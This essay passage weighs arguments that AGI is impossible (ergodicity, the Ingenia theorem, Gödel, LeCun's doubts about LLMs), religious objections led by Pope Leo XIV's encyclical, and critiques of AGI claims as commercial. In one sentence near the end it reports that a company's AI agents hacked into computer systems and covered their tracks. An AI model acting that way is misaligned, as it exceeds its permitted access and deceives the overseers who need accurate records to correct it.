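They call a system complex when its parts affect one another, energy keeps flowing in and out, its behaviour depends on context, and the range of its possible states changes. A mechanical watch, which engineers can describe with equations, is complicated but not complex in this sense.

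Landgrebe and Smith explain the second step using ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If players start with $100, after 100 rounds they have about $13,000 on average, because a few are very rich, but the typical player has about 50 cents.

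A machine learning model's low average error on past examples predicts its future performance only if future examples come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future always differs from the training data, and that a low training error therefore does not guarantee good performance in the future.

Landgrebe and Smith's own gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. A program that recorded a few hundred rounds could discover the two multipliers and their odds, which is all there is to know about the next round. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example is too simple to generalise, because real complex systems lack such recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on the lack of patterns, not on ergodicity, and human behaviour plainly has many patterns, or LLMs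 wouldn't work at all. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a model will fail, since people learn from the past without any guarantee about the future.

#### The objection from physics

The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, and the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they accept that the mind is physical, but they reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the equations for the brain and the exact starting state of some 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. Even a perfect simulation, they say, would follow only one path through a changing world and would not predict that world.

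They are right that nobody could measure a brain so precisely, though no developer plans to build AGI that way. Their last answer concedes most of what is in dispute, because a simulated brain that followed one path through the world would be doing what every person does, and it would be as capable as the person it copied. Their remaining claim, that people will never obtain the right model, is a prediction about researchers and not a limit on computers. Smith has put it this way himself, saying in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus.

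Another objection to Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that a machine may not need to model the whole system to match its abilities. They argue that intelligence needs the entire system because intoxication or illness in part of the brain can impair thinking. But damage to one part of a petrol engine can stop a car, and electric cars run without petrol engines. To show that intelligence is different, Landgrebe and Smith would have to rule out every other way of producing it.

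#### The objection from benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also deny that rising test scores refute their argument. Besides the faults in SWE-bench Verified, they cite a harder version, SWE-bench Pro, which includes software that was never public. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release and over 70% on the older test, though Landgrebe and Smith accept that harder tasks explain some of the gap. They also cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could guess the hidden answer, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

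These are good reasons to distrust the scores. Landgrebe and Smith admit that flawed tests don't support their own thesis either, since a bad test can't show that an ability is absent.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that, on tests that use fresh, constantly changing material, machines will fail with sequences of tokens that weren't in their training data. Taken literally, this prediction is contradicted by the new mathematical proofs and Astra's scores on the private ARC-AGI-3 games. Landgrebe and Smith discuss neither result, but they could reply that games and mathematics have fixed rules and so can be modelled mathematically. That would be consistent with their theory, but it would limit the prediction to open-ended activities such as conversation and management.

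The evidence on conversation now counts against them too. They argued in an earlier paper that AI models can't emulate dialogue because its context and the speakers' intentions keep shifting. Yet in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. The failed freelance projects fit the theory better, although the success rate on such projects has been rising.

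Landgrebe and Smith say another study already makes the failure obvious. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The models did well with few discs, but their performance collapsed as the number grew. However, a solution for 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that models sometimes described the pattern and deliberately stopped before running out of output space, and that the automatic scoring counted this as a failure to reason.

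### A proof about learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts, as Landgrebe and Smith do not, that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that an algorithm that behaves like a person exists. But the paper claims to prove that nobody can find that algorithm by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

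They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She can draw as many pairs as she likes from the true distribution of human behaviour. She has to find a program, small enough for her computer's memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

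Here, s is a random situation that takes n bits to describe, A(s) is the program's response, B_s is the set of human-like responses to s, and B is the set of all possible responses. If 2 of 100 possible responses are human-like, guessing succeeds 2% of the time. The program's success rate has to exceed that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n at 1,000 and a margin of 1/n, a success rate of 2.1% would be enough. Dr Ingenia herself needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

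Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it with resources that grow only as a fixed power of n. Going from 50 bits to 100 makes a method that takes n² steps four times slower, but it makes one that takes 2^n steps about a quadrillion times slower. Like most results of this type, the theorem assumes that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check, which is widely accepted but unproven.

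The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives pairs made up of a string of bits and a single bit, and a promise. Either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The proof then goes as follows:

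1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each single bit as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs, and repeat the whole procedure several times.
4. If any of the programs clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is almost certainly no such program.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no fast method.

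#### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns unlike any human behaviour. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and fail on those pairs without contradiction. The theorem is sound for a method that can learn any such pattern, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can do that.

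To show how flawed the proof is, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step of the proof still holds, so it would also be impossible to learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even be impossible to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For instance, a person playing chess makes legal moves, which rules out most of the patterns the proof allows. Learning methods also have built-in biases towards some patterns. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Nobody knows whether equally suitable biases exist for human behaviour as a whole.

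Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn them from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such algorithms, and a learner that could see the intermediate steps might learn them much more easily. Human behaviour could still be intractable to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved otherwise, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that it is. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) also uses their proof as an example of how formal analysis can expose flaws in a sceptical argument.

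#### What the theorem would predict

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems do not even approximately match human behaviour, and that anyone who finds them human-like hasn't tested them critically enough. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* that any AI built in the short term will be a decoy, which careful tests can expose. Zhao and colleagues distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's with a simple statistical model, which supports this claim.

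But the theorem is about a much lower standard, slightly better than chance, and LLMs seem to meet it easily. Writing the next word is a human behaviour, and the text so far is the situation. A model with a perplexity of 10 does far better than picking at random from tens of thousands of tokens. Defenders of the theorem can correctly reply that it concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so success in situations of any particular size can't refute it. But LLMs usually predict better when they have more preceding text.

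Even a valid version of the proof would apply only to systems that learn to imitate people from samples of human behavior, so it would not rule out other routes to AGI. Developers also train models by trial and error, and a system could outperform people at most work while behaving quite unlike them.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The oldest of the mathematical arguments uses a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, with the rules exact enough that a machine could check every step. For any consistent system S that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to build a sentence G that in effect means "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, then G would be false, and S, being consistent, cannot prove a falsehood of this kind. So S cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

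The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue against machine intelligence in 1961, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a mathematician's reasoning were equivalent to some consistent formal system S. She could follow Gödel's proof and see that a certain statement is true even though S cannot prove it, so her reasoning would go beyond S. The same argument applies to any proposed system, so Lucas and Penrose conclude that no program can match a human mathematician. Penrose adds that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

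The standard reply is that the mathematician can see that G is true only if she knows that S is consistent. If S describes all her own reasoning, it would be immensely complicated, and she may have no way of knowing whether it is consistent. Without that knowledge, she can establish only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove that too. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies results of this type to LLMs, accepts that human reasoning would have the same limit if it were a formal system. If people's reasoning is sometimes inconsistent, as it seems to be, the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply straightforwardly to LLMs, because they make mistakes and contradict themselves.

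Lucas and Penrose imply that people can recognise some mathematical truths that machines never will, but nobody has found an example that mathematicians use in practice. Almost all published mathematics fits within standard formal systems, and computers have been able to check a proof of Gödel's own theorem since the 1980s. The Lean proofs of 2026 suggest that the limit Lucas and Penrose describe would not stop a machine from doing most mathematicians' work. They don't refute the argument, because Lean is itself a formal system with unprovable sentences.

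### Impossible for computers, or only for LLMs

Yann LeCun believes that machines can reach human-level intelligence and is trying to build ones that do, although news reports often group him with these critics. He only doubts that LLMs will get there, partly because text contains too little information. In 2024 he calculated that the largest models learned from about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person over 100,000 years to read. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, or 50 times as much. He concludes that most of what people know about the world never gets into text.

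Another reason is that LLMs produce an answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 tokens. In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed a different design that would learn from video as well as other data. It would predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every detail, and use those predictions to compare possible actions before choosing one.

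LeCun's formula is correct only if mistakes can't be undone. Models now reread their work, run tests and correct themselves, and OpenAI's model could not have produced its Yang–Mills proof otherwise. Lean reported every error in that proof, so LeCun's argument is stronger for work where nothing reveals a mistake. METR found that agents succeed less often at longer tasks, as he would also expect, but the length of the tasks they can manage has kept growing. His 2022 prediction about the object on a pushed table has proved wrong.

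It is getting harder to say what would prove LeCun wrong, because the leading systems learn from images as well as text, are trained by trial and error, and use tools. If one of them became an AGI, LeCun could reasonably argue that it was no longer just an LLM, and his opponents that it had developed from one.

Lucas, Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith all claim that no computer can reach general intelligence. That claim has to cover every design, including those nobody has thought of, and a single AGI would refute it. The claim that a particular method won't work is much easier to defend. Dreyfus was mostly right that written rules wouldn't produce general intelligence, and LeCun may be right that LLMs won't, but developers can change their methods. LeCun's doubts therefore don't support the view that AGI is impossible, although people who hold that view often cite him.

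A different claim is that success cannot be guaranteed. Landgrebe and Smith's equations show only that learning from past data is not guaranteed to succeed, and van Rooij and colleagues' proof shows only that no fast method is certain to learn every pattern. Engineers had no guarantee of success with ImageNet either, and they succeeded. The lack of a guarantee does count against the claim that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that this claim requires a method that is bound to succeed, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

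A missed forecast doesn't show that AGI is impossible. Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, and the University at Buffalo replied "not by 2025, not ever!" when it announced Landgrebe and Smith's book. By most definitions of AGI, Landgrebe and Smith were right about 2025, but so were many people who expect AGI by 2030.

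## Religious objections

Building an AGI would refute Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument but not most religious objections, which don't depend on what machines will be able to do. Religious critics mainly object to developers' ideas about what a person is, the hopes some developers place in AI, and how few people control it.

The Catholic Church has developed these objections in the most detail. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a 117-paragraph note on artificial and human intelligence commissioned by Pope Francis, according to Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*. His successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal papal letter with much more authority than such a note. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent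 Humanity") on 15 May 2026. That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers in the Industrial Revolution. Leo XIV presented his letter ten days later at an event where Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke.

### What a person is

*Antiqua et Nova* describes AGI much as developers do, as a single system that could work across every field of thought. It objects to using the word "intelligence" in the same way for people and machines, but doesn't argue that AGI is impossible to build. When people call an AI intelligent, they mean that it performs certain tasks. Human intelligence, in the Vatican's account, is a faculty of the whole person, including the body. People learn from being ill, making peace after a quarrel, or watching a sunset, and what they learn shapes how they live with others. The Turing test leaves this out because it measures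 only the performance of particular intellectual tasks.

The note also relies on Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who distinguished two ways the same mind works. Reason moves step by step from one thought to the next, while intellect grasps a truth directly. Neural networks don't fit neatly into either category. They are very good at recognising a face at once, which looks more like direct grasp than step-by-step reasoning, but a follower of Aquinas could answer that matching a pattern is different from seeing that something is true.

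Leo is blunter in paragraphs 97 to 99 of his encyclical. The Spokesman-Review's *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed* reports his view that AI systems "do not possess a body, do not feel joy or pain", and do not know from within what love, work or friendship mean. He says they can imitate empathy without understanding what they produce, and that they have no moral conscience because they do not judge good and evil.

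The magazine Palladium traces these objections to personalism, which the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain developed in the 1930s. Maritain distinguished the individual, with a body, habits and a social role, from the person, a spiritual centre that can know and love God. On Palladium's reading, a model could know all of moral philosophy and always act well without being a moral being, and improving the model would not change that.

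Hubert Dreyfus also based his argument on the body, but he concluded that machines without one would fail at skilled tasks, a prediction that later systems have tested. The Vatican's conclusion is about understanding and moral standing, so Leo could accept every score that GPT-6 Astra achieved without revising it.

### Which premises need faith

Some of the premises in these texts are religious. People of any belief could accept the others, or reject them on the evidence.

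| Premise | Does it need faith? | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People have a spiritual soul that can know and love God | In Leo's version, yes | Nothing that an AI could do |
| Every human being bears the image of God, and no machine does | Yes | Nothing that an AI could do |
| AI has no body and no life of its own to learn from | No | Robots that learned from years of their own experience |
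| AI feels nothing | No, though belief in a soul makes it seem more certain | A reliable test for feeling, if anyone finds one |
| Only people can answer for a decision | No | A workable way to hold a machine responsible |
| Work, friendship and love are good in themselves | No | A convincing case that only their results matter |

Engineers could weaken the premise about the body by putting AI in robots. The Vatican's defenders could reply that a robot still isn't alive, and that nothing that happens to it matters to it because it doesn't grow or fear death. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similar secular argument that consciousness may depend on being alive.

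The argument about human worth needs less theology than it first seems to. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that people who define intelligence by the tasks it performs will start to value one another in the same way. It answers that a person's worth does not depend on ability, and that an unconscious patient has as much of it as anyone else. If worth did depend on cognitive ability, an AI that outperformed everyone at every cognitive task would be worth more than any human being, but a professor would also be worth more than a baby. Most people, religious or not, reject the idea that a professor is worth more than a baby, so they already have a reason to reject the conclusion about AI.

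That reasoning protects people but doesn't exclude machines. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks a being's interests count if it can suffer, so on his view an AI that could suffer would have a moral claim on us, as animals do. For believers, the image of God explains why all human beings, and nothing else, have a special worth. Edward Feser's argument that the human mind is more than the brain could support the same distinction, but anyone who accepts neither needs another reason to deny that a machine's interests could ever count.

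### Machines that outperform people

Evangelical Protestants had taken a similar position on human worth several years before the Vatican note. In 2019 the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of 12 articles. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* says it covers topics from data and privacy to AI's relationship with humanity. More than 70 religious leaders signed it, according to Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* (2026). The signatories expected AI to "far surpass many human abilities" but denied that it would ever have the same worth as people or satisfy the human longing for a perfect world.

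Southern Baptists adopted a resolution on AI at their annual meeting in 2023. The resolution, quoted in Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*, says that "God alone has the power to create life" and recognizes that new technologies offer "unprecedented opportunities for advancement". It also says that people's value comes from bearing God's image rather than from what they do or contribute. In June 2026, Southern Baptist leaders again distinguished people from "mere machines" in Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry*, which advises ministers on using AI in their work.

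None of these statements predicts that AI will stall. The 2019 signatories even conceded much of what developers now claim, though "many human abilities" falls short of the full range that most definitions of AGI require.

Leo's argument about work also assumes that the technology may succeed. He warns of a technically advanced society that guarantees jobs to only a few. He calls work "a requirement of the human condition", because people mature through it as well as earn an income. If AI stayed unreliable, few people would lose their jobs and the warning would hardly be needed. The warning is most relevant if a system meets OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI. A nonbeliever can accept this view of work, or answer that retired people and volunteers often find purpose without a paid job.

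### Jewish, Buddhist and Hindu views

The best-known Jewish text on artificial people is a short story in the Talmud. A sage called Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to him. When the man did not answer, Rabbi Zeira concluded that one of his colleagues had made him, and told him to return to dust. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi used the story to rule that such a creature, a golem, could not count towards the quorum of ten for public prayer. He reasoned that destroying it had not been murder, because it had not grown inside a human being, and that Rabbi Zeira would have kept it if it had been any use for prayer. An LLM could easily answer Rabbi Zeira, but it would still not have grown inside a human being, a requirement that, like bearing the image of God, has nothing to do with ability.

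Rabbi Mois Navon, an Israeli scholar and former computer engineer, considers humanlike robots that have no minds in *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021). Drawing on Jewish teaching about servants, he argues that owners should treat such robots decently because cruelty would corrupt the owner. His argument does not depend on whether machines can feel, the question that divides the Vatican and Anthropic.

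Buddhists generally deny that anyone has a permanent soul, so they have less reason to draw a fixed line between people and machines. In *Gentle Bridges*, a 1992 book of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama said he could not rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor and four colleagues argue that what a being is made of should not decide what we owe it. Drawing on Buddhism, they connect intelligence to care and compare beings by how far their goals reach. A dog may care about its next meal and its household, while a person may care about people who are not yet born. A bodhisattva, who vows to become enlightened for the sake of all sentient beings, sets no limit on that care. By this standard, a model that proves theorems but cares about nothing falls short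 in a way that benchmarks don't measure, though engineers might one day build one that cares.

Advaita Vedanta, a Hindu school, separates intelligence from consciousness. Its teachers treat the mind as an instrument that remembers and reasons, and consciousness as something that no instrument produces. On this view, an AI could have much of what a mind has without being conscious. According to a social media post reproduced in The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), Anthropic flew the Vedanta monk Swami Sarvapriyananda to its head office.

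These texts don't represent whole religions, but they show that religious belief does not by itself lead to the Vatican's conclusion, which depends on particular doctrines about the soul and creation. The Dalai Lama's answer allows a possibility that Leo rules out.

### Olah's reply at the Vatican

Olah leads the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models. At the launch, he said that developers grow these systems on a structure roughly modelled on the brain, rather than engineering them like a bridge, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder says AI models show signs of introspection*. He said his team had found evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease". He added that he did not know what this meant, according to Catholic Times' *Anthropic's Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI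 at Vatican presentation* (2026), but The Spokesman-Review's account omits this qualification.

An internal state functionally mirrors fear if threats trigger it and it changes behaviour much as fear does. A model that learns to predict what frightened people write might well develop such a state, whether or not it feels anything. Olah's findings are therefore compatible with Leo's claim that AI feels no joy or pain. Olah himself told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that he was "genuinely uncertain" whether models are conscious, and he thinks people should avoid harming them if there is a chance that they suffer. Leo expresses no doubt, and he needs the doctrine of the soul to justify that certainty, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines.

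The disagreement was sharper in private. Hale (2026), in *NYT*, describes a New York Times report that Olah saw the encyclical a few days early and proposed withdrawing from the launch because of the encyclical's position on machine consciousness. According to the report, he later lobbied the pope's advisers, but the pope did not change his position.

By then Anthropic had spent months consulting religious scholars. At a dinner in April, Navon noticed that Olah and his colleagues related to the company's model Claude "like a conscious being". Many of the 20 thinkers interviewed for The Indian Express article arrived sceptical and left willing to take the question seriously, and at least a few were convinced. Their change of view is evidence of how persuasive Anthropic's staff were, but it reveals little about Claude, because most of these scholars had no independent way to check the company's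 unpublished research.

### Idolatry and salvation by technology

In the Bible, an idol is something people make and then treat as a god. The Psalms mock idols for having mouths that cannot speak. *Antiqua et Nova* points out that AI does speak, or seems to, so it may be more seductive than a statue. It warns that people who have lost touch with God will look to AI for meaning and treat it as a being greater than themselves. Because people made AI, the document says, they would be worshipping humanity and would become slaves to their own work.

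Leo develops the charge in paragraphs 112 to 120 through the story of the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people who share one language try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them. Leo sees the same temptation in "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means" (quoted in Mint). He is concerned about people who use others to gain security and power for themselves.

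Pope Leo also rejects the hope that technology can provide salvation. The theologian Anna Rowlands, who spoke at the encyclical's launch, said it challenges the idea that AI can "save" humanity, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. The Washington Stand, an evangelical news site, approves of Leo's condemnation of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. As an example of the hope Leo rejects, Palladium cites Dario Amodei, who would like AI to speed up medicine so much that most people alive today could live as long as they want, though he says biology may not allow it.

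Some people in the industry talk about AI in religious terms. Jeremy Nixon, a former Google researcher, helped found AGI House, a group home in San Francisco where researchers from the leading companies meet. He told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Spokesman-Review) that AI would achieve what many religions claim their gods could, and he compared it to the Second Coming. Rayan Krishnan, whose company tests AI models, said that people talk of building a "machine God" and mean it literally. This is strong evidence that the idolatry charge fits part of the San Francisco scene, but nobody in the article estimates how many developers think this way.

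Nixon replies to Leo that AI will produce the promised benefits. It has begun to solve mathematical problems that people struggled with for decades, and he expects it to cure diseases too. But a cure for cancer would not refute the encyclical, because salvation in Christian teaching means reconciliation with God, which a healthy person who lives for 500 years may still lack. Nixon also laughed at the mention of Babel, because a Google project of that name had built translation software that he said let everyone speak the same language. In Genesis, however, the builders already share a language when they start the tower, and Leo objects to their purpose in building it.

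A developer could reasonably object that these criticisms misdescribe a technical forecast. The accuracy of METR's estimate of how long a task models can complete does not depend on what its staff believe about God, and accusing them of idolatry does not refute it. Sam Altman has also rejected the religious language. According to Mint, he wrote after the report about Anthropic's lobbying that he was "very uncomfortable" with people who ascribe "religious force" to AI models or surrender human judgement to them, and called this a real safety issue. He agrees with the Vatican on this, although he was also distancing OpenAI from a competitor.

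The objection works for measured trends but not for everything that developers promise. Demis Hassabis' plan to solve intelligence and then "everything else" goes far beyond any trend, because it assumes that the world's other problems remain unsolved for lack of intelligence. Many of those problems are conflicts over land, money or power, in which people already understand one another's aims. Life contains several kinds of good, and more intelligence won't necessarily supply the ones people lack. This part of the religious criticism doesn't depend on religious belief, and secular critics who call belief in AGI an ideology make a related charge.

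### Who decides

Developers use "alignment" for the work of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. In paragraphs 104 to 110 Leo deals with alignment, concentrated power, and the idea that AI's development is inevitable. He does not reject alignment, but he says it isn't enough unless people can openly discuss the ethical frameworks involved and judge them by shared standards of social justice. One can set out his reasoning like this:

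1. An aligned system acts on some particular set of values.
2. A few companies now choose those values, under pressure from competition and investors.
3. The more capable the system, the more power it gives to whoever chose its values.
4. Therefore people outside the companies need a say in choosing them.

None of these steps depends on faith, and the argument becomes more urgent if AGI is near. A technical solution to alignment wouldn't answer it, because a perfectly obedient system would give its owner the most power of all. Palladium adds a religious reason, which Leo also relies on, that only beings with a spiritual nature can make truly moral decisions. The secular equivalent is accountability. A court can make an official explain a decision and can punish misconduct, but punishment can't deprive a model of anything.

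Olah conceded much of the second step at the launch. He said that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, and that the companies need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Such independence is hard to arrange. Many of the scholars at meetings held by his own company, Anthropic, had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research, so they cannot share everything they would need to criticise it publicly. The Indian Express also reports a complaint that treating models as independent beings distracts from the people who built them and conveniently relieves company leaders of guilt.

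At the launch, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed", a demand that makes sense only if people can still change its course. No one has proved that AGI is inevitable, which supports him. If a company argues that it can't stop alone while its competitors carry on, that is a reason for agreements or laws that bind all of them.

His proposals had a mixed reception in the industry. Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter, welcomed the call to share the patents, data and infrastructure behind AI more widely. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, asked how anyone would stop governments from using new powers over AI to censor and monitor citizens. This is a serious objection to state control, which would move power from a few companies to a few officials. It is a weaker objection to Catholic social teaching, which holds that decisions should be made as close as possible to the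 people they affect. But that principle is difficult to apply to an AI model used by hundreds of millions of people.

Nixon dismissed the encyclical more broadly. He said it read like many existing policy papers, and that the Church had no position of its own because "they don't understand it". Leo admits that the Church has no technical answers. Technical knowledge matters for Leo's claim that models understand nothing, but it isn't needed to ask who owns them. Nixon is partly right about originality. Many secular writers also want AI companies to be more accountable, but they don't usually derive this from Maritain's account of the person.

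American evangelicals make similar demands. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) issued a policy statement on AI in autumn 2026, Mint reports. The NAE bases its AI policy work on Genesis 1:26–27, where God makes people in his own image, and wants state and federal laws that protect the most vulnerable. Its president, Walter Kim, wrote in July that "we must shape AI before it shapes us". Kim (2026) argues in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* that the moral purpose needed to guide the technology won't emerge by itself.

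Kim was also among the Christian and Jewish leaders who signed a joint statement in Rome in October 2025. They wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* lists the statement's five principles as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity or the common good. Both believers and nonbelievers could accept these principles, which makes them a strong basis for cooperation. But the principles don't settle whether anyone should build AGI, so most developers could also accept them without changing their plans.

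The Muslim scholars Amana Raquib, Junaid Qadir and two colleagues propose a more specific standard in *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (2022). They would judge AI by the virtues it encourages and by the higher objectives of Islamic law, which traditionally include protecting faith, life, intellect, family and property. A tool that made its users richer but weakened their ability to think would do badly by this standard, even if it worked as its developers intended. Protecting faith is a religious aim, but secular governments already try to protect the other four.

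### Believers who take the warnings seriously

Some Christians think the developers may be right about how powerful and dangerous AI will become. Russell Moore, who led the Southern Baptists' policy arm when it published the 2019 statement, makes the point in the headline of a September column for Christianity Today, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). He notes that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks why no one cares.

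Moore's headline separates a person's motives from the accuracy of his warning, which the idolatry charge can easily confuse. Someone may be vain, or hope to build a god, and still be right about the machine's dangers. Agreement among company heads is weak evidence by itself, because they share much of the same information and many of the same interests. But by September there was also evidence from an incident in which, according to The Indian Express, a company's AI agents hacked into computer systems and covered their tracks. This supports the warning about control, but it doesn't show that AGI is near, since a system can be dangerous without being general.

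About a dozen other evangelical leaders wrote to Donald Trump with similar fears about "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that no one knows how to control", according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals dub Trump 'AI president,' call for advisory council*. But they were also optimistic about the technology and wanted Trump to lead the country into the age of AI.

Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, fits AI into the end times described in the Book of Revelation. "AI wants to be God," he told his congregation. But he hopes that it will cure illnesses, and he agrees with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead. Hutchinson told Tim Higgins of The Wall Street Journal, whose column Mint republished, that predictions of doom make people think the preacher must have been right. Such predictions may well bring him new listeners, but his reading of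 Revelation adds no support to the developers' forecasts, because Christians have been matching that book to the rulers and inventions of their own day for centuries.

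## The charge that AGI claims serve commercial and ideological interests

Secular social critics explain claims that AGI is near by what people gain from making them. Some say the claims bring companies money and political favour. Others say the people making them hold an ideology in which AGI leads to paradise or extinction.

### What companies gain

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make the commercial argument. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a vague term that helps technology companies raise billions and avoid accountability. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, makes a similar case in *The AGI Mythology* (2025). Together their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

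1. "AGI" has no fixed meaning, so nobody can show that a promise of AGI has failed.
2. Companies attract money and political support when people believe the promise.
3. Belief in the promise also draws attention away from the harm that present products do.
4. Therefore people should treat claims of near AGI as bids for money and power, and not as forecasts.

The promise of AGI is vague enough to be used to excuse almost any harm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that we shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. AI Now points out that people who sold technical fixes in the past at least had to show how they would work, while Schmidt does not. His answer also leaves out the political will and international cooperation that any solution needs. Sam Altman has proposed "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AGI's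 computing power. Hanna and Bender doubt that a chance to direct a supercomputer would meet anyone's needs, and they call claims of AGI a cover for abandoning the present social contract.

AGI also looks inevitable to people who believe that if one company holds back, another will build it. AI Now says this view gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. The usual approach to reaching AGI, using more data and computing power, favours the few companies that already control both.

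Claims that AGI is near also give engineers authority. If AGI is about to transform every job, nurses are merely among the people affected, and their knowledge of patients no longer gives them a say in how hospitals use AI. AI Now gives an example of what can go wrong when outsiders take over a field. Researchers announced in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials, and two materials chemists then criticised them for missing systematic errors.

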